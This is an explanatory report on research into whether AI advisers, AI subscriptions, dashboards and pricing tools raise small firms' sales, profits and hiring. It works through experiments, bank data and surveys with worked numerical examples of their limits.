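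Average monthly profits among owners with the adviser rose by 37%, from 19,010 Kenyan shillings before the experiment to 25,987 afterwards, but profits in the control group rose too, by 28%. The adviser's group gained only 1,375 shillings a month more (less than $10), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with the adviser having any effect on profits from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 20%.

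The small average effect combines opposite effects on weaker and stronger businesses. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that were doing better or worse than the median before the experiment. The adviser reduced profits and revenue by nearly 10% in the weaker half and raised them by about 15% in the stronger half. The loss is statistically significant and the gain only weakly so, both before and after Otis and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made.

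This is the reverse of what happened in customer service, where AI assistants helped the weakest workers most. A service worker can send a suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to choose advice that suits the business and carry it out. The researchers first thought that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the version published in 2026, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they conclude that the stronger and weaker halves differed in which advice they followed, not in what they asked or what the adviser told them.

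The researchers use cutting prices as an example of harmful advice and renting out new gaming accessories as an example of good advice. A discount can hurt because it reduces the profit on each sale. A shop that buys a shirt for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 20 shillings. If it cuts the price by 10%, it earns only 10 shillings per shirt and has to sell twice as many to make the same profit.

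The owners reported their own results, so those who liked the adviser may have exaggerated. Giving the control group a guide should have reduced this bias, because both groups had received something. Some of the control group also had access to AI already, since 38% of them used ChatGPT at least once a week. The experiment therefore measured what the adviser added to the tools owners already had. (The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, puts the share of all participants who had never used generative AI at 80%, which is impossible if 36% of them used ChatGPT every week.)

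GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one should give better advice. But owners would still have to choose between suggestions, and the weaker owners chose poorly when they used GPT-4.

### Teaching startups where to use AI

A more recent experiment tested whether firms gain from learning how others use AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 high-growth startups. All of them got access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

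The startups with the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for workers did not change.

Both groups had AI, so the difference measures the benefit of knowing where to use it, rather than of having it. The average is also a poor guide to a typical startup, because the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $40,000 each. If the case studies double the revenue of those ten and don't affect the rest, average revenue still rises from $4,900 to $8,900, or about 1.8 times as much.

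High-growth startups also have much more room to grow than most small firms. One went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the ten-week programme by using AI to check compliance and price its bids. A bakery that has regular customers and already bakes at full capacity is unlikely to grow that fast.

Other trials cover more ordinary businesses. In *AI Adoption*, Aristidou (2025) registered a British trial of ways to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. It runs until the end of 2026. *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* describes a Czech trial of a workshop series called AI Klub. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes an ongoing trial in Kampala of whether a language model can replace a human mentor. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* may be the most useful on jobs, because the researchers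 plan to measure employment as well as sales and profits.

### Regular payers and firms that only tried AI

The JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026), published on 3 December, used bank records from about 124,000 small businesses. It is much larger than either experiment but did not assign AI at random. It compared firms that started paying for AI consistently with firms that had tried AI but did not use it regularly.

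The regular payers brought in about $47,000 more revenue than the others in their first year, according to *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 4% of the average firm's $1.2 million revenue in the year before it became a regular payer. Expenses rose by about $31,000, and profit margins were "largely unchanged". The institute thinks this looks more like firms expanding than cutting costs.

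The gains depended on the firm's age. Between 13 and 18 months after they started paying regularly, firms aged four to seven years had 7.3% more revenue than the comparison group, and those aged three or younger had 6.1% more. Firms aged eight or more had no statistically significant gain at any point in the 18 months.

The method resembles difference-in-differences. The comparison group is firms that had at least tried AI, which is better than using firms that never paid for it. The comparison firms' owners were also curious enough to spend money on AI, so curiosity alone can't explain the gap.

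But firms choose whether to keep paying, and how business is going may affect that choice. Imagine that AI has no effect on revenue. Of 100 firms that try it, 50 then grow by 10% and 50 shrink by 10%. If 60% of the growing firms keep their subscriptions but only 40% of the shrinking ones do, the two groups look like this:

| Group | Growing firms | Shrinking firms | Average change in revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
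| Keep paying | 30 | 20 | +2% |
| Stop paying | 20 | 30 | –2% |

The gap is four percentage points, about the same as in the bank's data, even though AI had no effect. An owner might also subscribe because a big new contract has brought in more paperwork. Revenue would then rise after the subscription started, but the contract would be the cause.

The results for older firms are weak evidence against this explanation. Older firms presumably also cancel subscriptions when business is bad, which should have produced a gap among them too. But young firms' sales tend to vary more, so the same behaviour would create a larger gap among young firms. The lack of a significant gain also does not prove that older firms gained nothing.

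Other errors could make the estimate too low or too high. Some firms in the comparison group may have switched to free AI tools, which would make the effect of AI look too small. The records cover only Chase accounts, so a firm that moved more of its banking to Chase would seem to have grown.

### How revenue can rise while margins stay the same

If revenue rises by $47,000 and expenses by $31,000, the firm has $16,000 left over. This may seem to contradict the finding that margins barely changed, but the margin is a share of revenue:

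margin = (revenue – expenses) ÷ revenue

The table shows what happens to a firm with $1.2 million in revenue for three assumed starting margins.

| Margin before | Profit before | Profit after | Margin after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $120,000 | $136,000 | 10.9% |
| 20% | $240,000 | $256,000 | 20.5% |
| 34% | $408,000 | $424,000 | 34.0% |

The margin rises by less than one percentage point in every row, but a firm that started with a 10% margin would make 13% more profit, so its owner may still be better off. The $16,000 is very uncertain because it is the difference between two estimates that each have a margin of error. Bank records also show when money moves rather than when a firm earns it, so buying a delivery van raises expenses at once even though it should pay off over years.

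AI subscriptions can account for only a small part of the $31,000 in extra expenses. Most small firms that paid for AI spent no more than $50 on it in July 2026, according to Chase (2026). At $50 a month, a year of AI costs $600, or about 2% of the extra expenses. Software and digital marketing took up a larger share of regular payers' card spending. Firms that sell more also usually have to buy more stock and pay for more hours of work.

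The extra marketing makes it harder to tell whether AI caused the extra sales. An owner may have used AI to write advertisements that would not otherwise have existed, or may have decided to advertise more and subscribed to AI as part of the same plan. It also seems unlikely that a $600 subscription typically left a firm $16,000 better off, so at least some of the regular payers would probably have grown anyway.

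### What owners say AI has done

Surveys of owners are weaker evidence, because an owner can't see what sales would have been without AI. They mainly show what owners believe. The most detailed survey is Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026), which covers firms with up to about 100 employees in four countries. The table shows whether firms that use AI said in January 2026 that it had increased or decreased various things.

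| What AI affected | US, increased | US, decreased | UK, increased | UK, decreased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 43% | 2% | 43% | 4% |
| Employment | 17% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Costs | 17% | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Length of workdays | 8% | 27% | 12% | 26% |

Owners think AI helps sales more than it cuts costs, which fits the bank's finding. But their answers don't show how large any of the changes were.

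Intuit sells accounting software with AI features, so it benefits if small firms think AI is worthwhile. Academic economists developed the methods, which is reassuring, but all respondents were paid and some were Intuit customers.

One headline figure may also be too high. Intuit QuickBooks reports that 78% of American firms using AI say it has improved their productivity. According to a note under the chart, this counts the top three answers on a five-point scale, and the third answer is "neutral". If the note is correct, the 78% includes some firms that saw no improvement.

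The owners' optimism also contrasts with how small firms were doing. By Intuit's own estimates, American firms with one to nine employees lost 49,100 jobs in 2025, and their average revenue fell by 3.46% after inflation. AI may have prevented a larger fall, or owners may have credited it with sales they would have made anyway.

Of the American firms that paid for AI in 2024, 86% paid again in 2025, although a single payment in each year was enough to count. This suggests that owners find AI worth its price, but the price is low. A $30 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves an hour and a half of work a month at the median service wage.

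In *Empowering Small Business* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American businesses, calls AI "a job growth engine for small businesses" because 47% of them say it is creating jobs, while 6% say it is enabling them to reduce headcount. The 47% is almost three times the share of American AI users who told Intuit that AI had increased employment. Differences in question wording may explain part of the gap, since an owner can believe that AI is creating jobs without having hired anyone.

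TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload* criticises a Chamber survey for recording opinions without asking for productivity figures from before and after firms adopted AI. It also cites a Census working paper in which only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. Surveys with very different sponsors therefore find that few small firms have cut jobs because of AI, but their estimates of how many have created jobs differ much more.

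### Why "AI users hire more" is not an effect of AI

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also reports that small firms using AI are at least seven percentage points more likely than others to report growth in sales, profits and staff. The Chamber presents this as evidence that AI leads to job growth, but ambitious owners are more likely to hire and to buy AI. In the Intuit data, 38% of American firms that aimed for fast growth had paid for AI, compared with 16% of those that wanted to stay as they were.

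That difference is large enough to produce the Chamber's gap by itself. Suppose 500 firms want fast growth, 500 want stability, and AI has no effect on hiring. Half of the first group and a fifth of the second hire someone during the year, whether or not they use AI.

| Owner's goal | Pay for AI | Of these, hired | Do not pay | Of these, hired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast growth | 190 | 95 | 310 | 155 |
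| Stability | 80 | 16 | 420 | 84 |
| Total | 270 | 111 (41%) | 730 | 239 (33%) |

Firms that pay for AI are eight percentage points more likely to have hired someone, although AI caused none of the hiring. A researcher could remove the gap by comparing only firms whose owners have the same goal. In practice, owners also differ in energy, skill, access to credit and many other ways that are hard to measure.

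In the Chamber's own results, firms that use two or more technology platforms of any kind are about ten percentage points more likely to report growth than firms that use less technology. The gap for AI may therefore reflect a general difference between owners who like new technology and those who don't.

### Hires that never happened

A small firm can also use AI to avoid hiring, and surveys that ask about changes in employment will miss this. If a shop with four employees needs a fifth but uses AI instead, its owner can truthfully say that employment did not change. PYMNTS's *60% of Small Business AI Users Do More Without Adding Staff* (2026) found that decisions not to hire a full-time employee were 9.7 percentage points more common than layoffs. Managers of larger service departments also leave jobs unfilled more often than they dismiss people.

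It is hard to know how many of those jobs would have existed without AI. An owner who has vaguely considered hiring someone for years may now say that AI made the hire unnecessary.

Firms can also cut back on freelancers, who don't appear in their headcount. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms that spent more of their budget on online labour marketplaces were more likely to replace labour with AI. The firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. At that rate, a one-person business that used to pay a freelancer $1,000 a year for product descriptions might now spend $30 on AI instead. The paper notes that total demand for labour could still rise, for example if firms need more people to set up and maintain AI systems.

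Hiring plans seem to depend on company size. In a survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), larger companies were more likely to expect cuts in routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones were more likely to expect new technical jobs. One reason may be that small firms have few clerical jobs to cut. If one person answers the phone, sends invoices and orders stock, that person still has most of their work to do after the phone calls are automated.

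### How much of this evidence concerns chatbots?

None of these studies measures what happens to a small firm that installs a chatbot for its customers. The Kenyan chatbot advised the firms' owners. The JPMorganChase Institute counted payments for all kinds of AI services, so a firm that bought photo-editing software could count as a regular payer.

About 36% of American firms that use AI told Intuit that it helps them with customer service. These firms may not have a chatbot that answers customers, and Intuit does not report their revenue or employment results separately.

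The experiment with startups gives a reason to expect less from chatbots than from some other uses of AI, though it did not compare them. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a customer service chatbot as one of the obvious uses that most business leaders turn to first, and sees more potential in rethinking how a firm's tasks fit together. One field services startup in the experiment rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as a series of connected AI tools.

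The experiment on a large shopping platform, described above, is still the best evidence on chatbots and sales. An owner deciding whether to buy a chatbot can learn more from their shop's unanswered enquiries than from the $47,000 figure.

### Why gains may come late or not at all

**Reorganisation** takes time and money. Lichtenberg compares AI with electric power, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Many American factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the belts that drove every machine from a central source, and productivity hardly changed. Productivity rose once factories put a small motor on each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work. That happened mainly in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

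Output can fall at first because staff spend time on the new system while still running the old one. Economists call this dip and later rise a productivity J-curve. For a small firm, 40 hours of set-up work at the median service wage costs $861, compared with $600 for a year of AI subscriptions at $50 a month.

This could explain why older firms in the bank's data did not gain. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, suggests that some of them have established processes that are harder to combine with AI, or lack the staff to do it, but says the idea can't be tested with this data. Older owners may want to grow less, or their firms may already have all the customers they can serve.

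The history of electricity can also be used to excuse any technology that disappoints. If gains can take 40 years to arrive, no result from the first 18 months can prove that they will never come. The startup experiment is better evidence that reorganisation matters, because the firms that learned about it were chosen at random.

**Saved time may not increase sales.** McElheran, Yang and Kroff (2026) point out that researchers have found productivity gains from AI in narrow settings such as software development. But a firm's output depends on its slowest step. If the six-person bakery answers enquiries twice as fast but its oven is already full, it can't sell more cakes. The owner benefits by getting home earlier, but this doesn't raise revenue.

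Many firms have also done little more than buy the software. Baslandze and colleagues describe AI use as widespread but shallow, with most companies mainly paying for subscriptions. They think revenue from AI is arriving late. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity over three years, which could mean the effect is either delayed or small.

**Competitors can adopt the same tools.** Suppose ten shops in a town each sell $1.2 million a year. One starts using AI and its sales rise 4%, or $48,000. All of that comes from the other nine, which lose about $5,300 each. A study comparing the first shop with its rivals would find an advantage of about $53,300, although total sales had not changed. Once the other nine adopt AI too, sales may return to $1.2 million each, and all ten shops will be paying for the software. The shops would then earn no more than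 before, though customers might get faster answers or lower prices.

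## Do data analytics tools help small firms?

Small online sellers seem to sell more once they have a dashboard showing how their shop is doing. In a randomised rollout at eBay, access to one raised weekly sales by 3.6% on average. The evidence on tools that forecast demand or recommend prices comes mostly from factories, a large retailer and laboratories. Such tools need more data than many small firms have, and someone has to find time to act on the results.

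### What the tools do

Dashboards put a firm's sales figures on one screen. An owner might see that sales fell last month although just as many people visited the site, which suggests a problem with prices or product pages rather than advertising.

**Forecasting tools** predict how much of each product customers will buy. Sellers often use simple methods, such as an average of recent weeks, according to *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026). A seller needs more spare stock when the forecast is less certain.

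**Pricing tools** suggest or set prices. Many follow rules that the seller chooses, such as "if a competitor is cheaper, match their price".

**Customer targeting** software decides who sees an advertisement or gets an email, for example people who bought running shoes a year ago.

Language models let an owner ask "which products sold worse than last spring?" in plain words. The model writes a database query, runs it and explains the answer. The owner doesn't need to learn to write queries, but the model may count cancelled orders as sales, and it can't make up for a shop having too few orders to analyse.

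### From a sales record to a decision

Suppose the six-person bakery described above bakes 40 sourdough loaves every Saturday. Each loaf sells for $6 and needs $2 of ingredients, and the bakery throws away any it doesn't sell. Over ten Saturdays, it sold all 40 loaves on five days and 34, 36, 37, 38 and 39 on the others. It sold an average of 38.4, so the owner might decide to bake only 38.

But the till also records when each loaf sold. On the five days when the bread ran out, the pace of sales suggests that customers would have bought 42, 44, 46, 48 and 52 loaves. Another loaf is worth baking if:

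chance that it sells × price > cost of ingredients

Here the chance has to be more than one in three. A 44th loaf would have sold on four of the ten Saturdays and a 45th on only three, so the bakery should bake 44.

| Loaves baked | Average sold | Sales | Ingredients | Gross profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 38 | 37.3 | $223.80 | $76 | $147.80 |
| 40 | 38.4 | $230.40 | $80 | $150.40 |
| 44 | 40.2 | $241.20 | $88 | $153.20 |
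| 52 | 41.6 | $249.60 | $104 | $145.60 |

Baking 44 loaves instead of 40 earns an extra $2.80 per Saturday, or about $146 a year. Sales rise by 4.7% but gross profit by only 1.9%, because the bakery pays for four more loaves and sells fewer than two of them on average. The gain would be smaller if customers who find the sourdough sold out bought a different loaf.

Larger retailers have the same problem with missing sales. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) used records from 898 stores in 18 cities and found that forecasts based on raw sales systematically underestimated demand.

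Sales records can be even more misleading about prices. Imagine a gift shop that buys candles for $6 each and sells 100 a week at $10. In the week of the town festival, the owner cuts the price to $9 and sells 150. Gross profit rises from $400 to $450, so the discount looks like a success. But if the festival alone would have raised sales to 120, the shop would have earned $480 at full price, and the discount reduced its profit by $30.

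*Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) simulates shops where merchants, like this owner, plan more discounts for weeks when demand is already strong. Software that learns from these shops' sales records may overestimate the effect of discounts by counting sales that would have happened anyway. The owner could avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which weeks get a discount.

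### The eBay experiment

The best evidence on small firms comes from *Helping Small Businesses Become More Data-Driven* (Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2024). The paper studies Seller Hub, a dashboard that shows eBay sellers their sales, page views, conversion rate and customer feedback. The dashboard also lists orders that need attention and suggests how to improve a listing.

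On six dates between May and July 2016, eBay invited groups of sellers to use the tool, and it invited the remaining sellers in August. The last two digits of a scrambled user number determined each seller's date, so the assignment was effectively random. The researchers followed 184,222 American sellers with at least $10,000 in sales the year before. About 90% of them sold less than $120,000 a year.

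Weekly sales rose by 3.6% among sellers with access to the dashboard, compared with those still waiting for it. Access increased use of the dashboard by 29.5 percentage points. Adjusting for take-up, as in the Alibaba experiment, gives a gain of 12.5% for sellers who used the dashboard. Bar-Gill and colleagues treat 12.5% as an upper limit, because the invitation may have reminded some sellers to use other software they already had.

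Their results for early adopters suggest this matters. Sellers who signed up within a week gained 3.7%, but they make up only about a fifth of the sample, so they account for less than one percentage point of the 3.6% average gain. Sellers who signed up later would have had to gain roughly 30% to explain the rest. It seems more likely that the invitation also affected sellers who never used the dashboard, or that the estimates are less precise than they appear.

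The size of the gain in dollars is also uncertain. The number of items sold rose by only 1.3%, and average prices did not change detectably, which would normally mean a much smaller rise in sales than the reported 3.6%. The figures probably differ because the researchers used the logarithm of sales plus one dollar, and sellers sold nothing in about a quarter of the weeks. On a logarithmic scale, going from no sales to a single $50 sale is a very large increase.

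The gain was 3% for the smallest sellers and 4% for those with annual sales between $120,000 and $1 million. Those with sales above $1 million had no significant gain, perhaps because they already had other tools, but there were only 1,135 sellers in this group.

Some of the extra sales would probably have gone to competitors otherwise. Good feedback moves a seller's listings up in eBay's search results, which pushes other listings down. The advantage may shrink once every seller has the same dashboard, as in the earlier example of ten shops that all adopt AI.

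### Retailers that chose a dashboard

*The Value of Descriptive Analytics* (Berman and Israeli, 2022) reports larger gains among more than 1,500 online retailers. Average weekly revenue rose 4–10% after a retailer adopted a dashboard, but only if somebody at the firm used it.

These retailers chose when to adopt, so Berman and Israeli used synthetic difference-in-differences. This method compares the retailers that adopted with a weighted mix of others, chosen so that the mix had a similar sales trend before adoption. It can't rule out that owners bought the dashboard just as they were starting to expand. A working paper by Berman and Israeli (2020) had estimated a gain of 13–20% with a smaller sample and a different method, so the result depends on the comparison used.

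According to the working paper, the dashboard combined data from a retailer's online store, payment services and Amazon into more than 20 measures, and generally cost less than 1% of annual revenue. Nearly all the retailers already had Google Analytics, so the study measures what the new dashboard added. Only the smallest retailers in the sample benefited, and even these had at least $100,000 in annual revenue.

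A retailer breaks even when:

gross margin on extra sales = cost of the dashboard ÷ rise in revenue

If the dashboard costs 1% of revenue and sales rise by 4%, the retailer needs a gross margin of at least 25% on the extra sales to cover the cost, or 10% if sales rise by 10%. Neither figure includes the cost of any other software the retailer buys.

### Better decisions, or other tools?

A dashboard could raise sales directly if an owner sees a problem and fixes it. It could also help indirectly by showing whether other tools work. For example, a shop that adds personalised recommendations can't easily tell whether they help unless it tracks repeat purchases.

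Berman and Israeli's evidence favours the indirect route. Changes in prices or advertising did not explain the gains. The retailers had added software for managing customer relationships, personalising their sites and finding new customers. This software was associated with higher revenue only where somebody also used the dashboard. Retailers got more customers and more repeat business, but the average order was no larger.

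The retailers chose these other tools too, so the pattern could again be due to more energetic owners. Berman and Israeli say they could not fully test which steps caused the gain.

On eBay, sellers with access to Seller Hub added 0.9% more new listings, and their feedback scores rose by 0.2%. This looks more like a direct effect of the tool, though not necessarily of its data analysis. Early adopters opened the overview page about 25 times a week but the performance reports less than once a week. The overview page also shows buyers' messages and orders waiting to be shipped, so part of the gain may have come from answering and shipping faster.

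Each weekly visit to the performance reports was associated with 1.4% higher sales. But eBay did not randomise those visits, and sellers may look at the reports more often when business is good.

### Which factories gained from forecasts?

Predictive analytics means using statistical models to forecast things such as demand or production. *The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) used a mandatory Census survey of more than 30,000 American factories and found that those using predictive analytics were 1–3% more productive. With the full set of adjustments, the difference was 1.45%. For a factory with $32 million in annual sales, that is about $464,000 more in sales each year from the same workers, machines and materials.

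Factories that use predictive analytics may do better simply because well-run factories are more likely to adopt it. The researchers tested this in two ways, one of which was to compare adopters with non-adopters over time. Factories that adopted predictive analytics between 2010 and 2015 were no more productive than non-adopters up to 2013, but were ahead by 2014. That timing is hard to explain if high productivity led to adoption.

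They also used the fact that regulators require some factories to collect data, for example on emissions, which makes those factories more likely to use forecasts. By this method, using forecasts monthly instead of yearly raised productivity by about 5%, nearly six times the simpler estimate of 0.9%. The researchers suggest that survey errors made the simpler estimate too low, or that regulated factories had more to gain. But the required data collection could also raise productivity in ways unrelated to forecasts, and then the 5% would be too high.

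The gains were almost entirely limited to certain factories:

| Feature of the factory | Gain with it | Gain without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer equipment in the top tenth | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of graduates in the top quarter | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Continuous-flow production | 3.1% | 0.1% |

None of the gains in the last column is statistically different from zero. A continuous-flow factory makes large amounts of similar products, such as cardboard boxes, so its past data are a good guide to future production. A joinery that builds a different staircase for each customer learns much less from its past orders.

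These results provide little evidence about the smallest manufacturers. The typical factory in the survey had about 96 employees, and 73% belonged to companies with more than one site.

### Newer pricing tools

*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 experiments covering 6.2 million articles at an online retailer, in which a pricing algorithm improved sales, revenue and profit compared with manual pricing. The paper suggests the method works best in markets with a lot of data. The experiments lasted only seven days on average, which is too short to show whether customers learn to wait for discounts.

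Small online sellers are more likely to use rule-based pricing software. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) tested common features of this software in a laboratory. Pairs of participants set rules for prices between 2 and 10 over 50 rounds, with no production costs, and the seller with the lower price won the only customer in each round. Some participants saw warnings about price wars, some could choose ready-made strategies and others could ask a language model for advice.

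Most of these features raised prices. Prices were highest when participants could choose a ready-made strategy of responding in kind to the other seller. Advice from a language model did not raise them further. However, in simulations where language models competed against each other, those designed to reason through problems charged substantially more than people did.

A pricing tool can therefore raise profits without making better predictions. If both sellers split the customers, each earns an average of 1 per round when both charge 2 and 5 when both charge 10, and customers pay the whole difference. Real markets usually have more than two sellers, which makes high prices harder to maintain, but a small shop that earns more with such software still can't assume it has found a better price for its own customers.

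### What 50 orders can tell an owner

Suppose a shop's orders arrive at random and average $60, with a standard deviation of $60. The margin of error for a month's sales, as a share of the total, is:

1.96 × √(1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)²) ÷ √(number of orders)

With these figures, that is 2.77 divided by the square root of the number of orders.

| Orders per month | Average sales | Normal range from chance alone | Margin of error |
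|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | $3,000 | $1,800–4,200 | ±39% |
| 5,000 | $300,000 | $288,000–312,000 | ±4% |

A 20% drop in monthly sales is a serious warning for the larger shop but normal for the smaller one. A forecast for the smaller shop will also be wrong by hundreds of dollars in many months, even if the software's estimate of average sales is exactly right.

The small shop couldn't tell whether its dashboard was raising sales. To have a 50% chance of detecting a 3.6% rise, a shop needs almost 12,000 orders before it starts using the dashboard and as many afterwards. A shop with 5,000 orders a month would reach that total in less than five months, but one with 50 a month would need about 40 years. Larger shops have a similar problem with individual products, because 5,000 orders spread over 1,000 products average only five each.

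The smallest retailers probably benefited from dashboards because many useful facts don't require statistics. An owner can see at a glance that a listing has no photograph or that three orders are late. Small firms can also use tools that draw on other firms' data. Seller Hub, for example, compared a seller's prices and shipping costs with those of similar listings.

Asking a language model to answer in place of the missing customers is a riskier solution. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) tested this in a study of which product features people prefer. When researchers simply added artificial answers to a small sample of real ones, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 20–29% of the time. The models were old (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). Statistical corrections largely solved the problem, but an owner who asks a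 chatbot what customers want would not apply those corrections.

### Time to act on the results

Somebody also has to read the figures, decide what to change and change it. The typical small eBay seller sold about $31,000 a year, so a 3.6% rise would add roughly $1,100 in sales. If 30% of that is gross profit, the seller would earn about $335 more a year. At the median American service wage used above, that would pay for 18 minutes of work a week.
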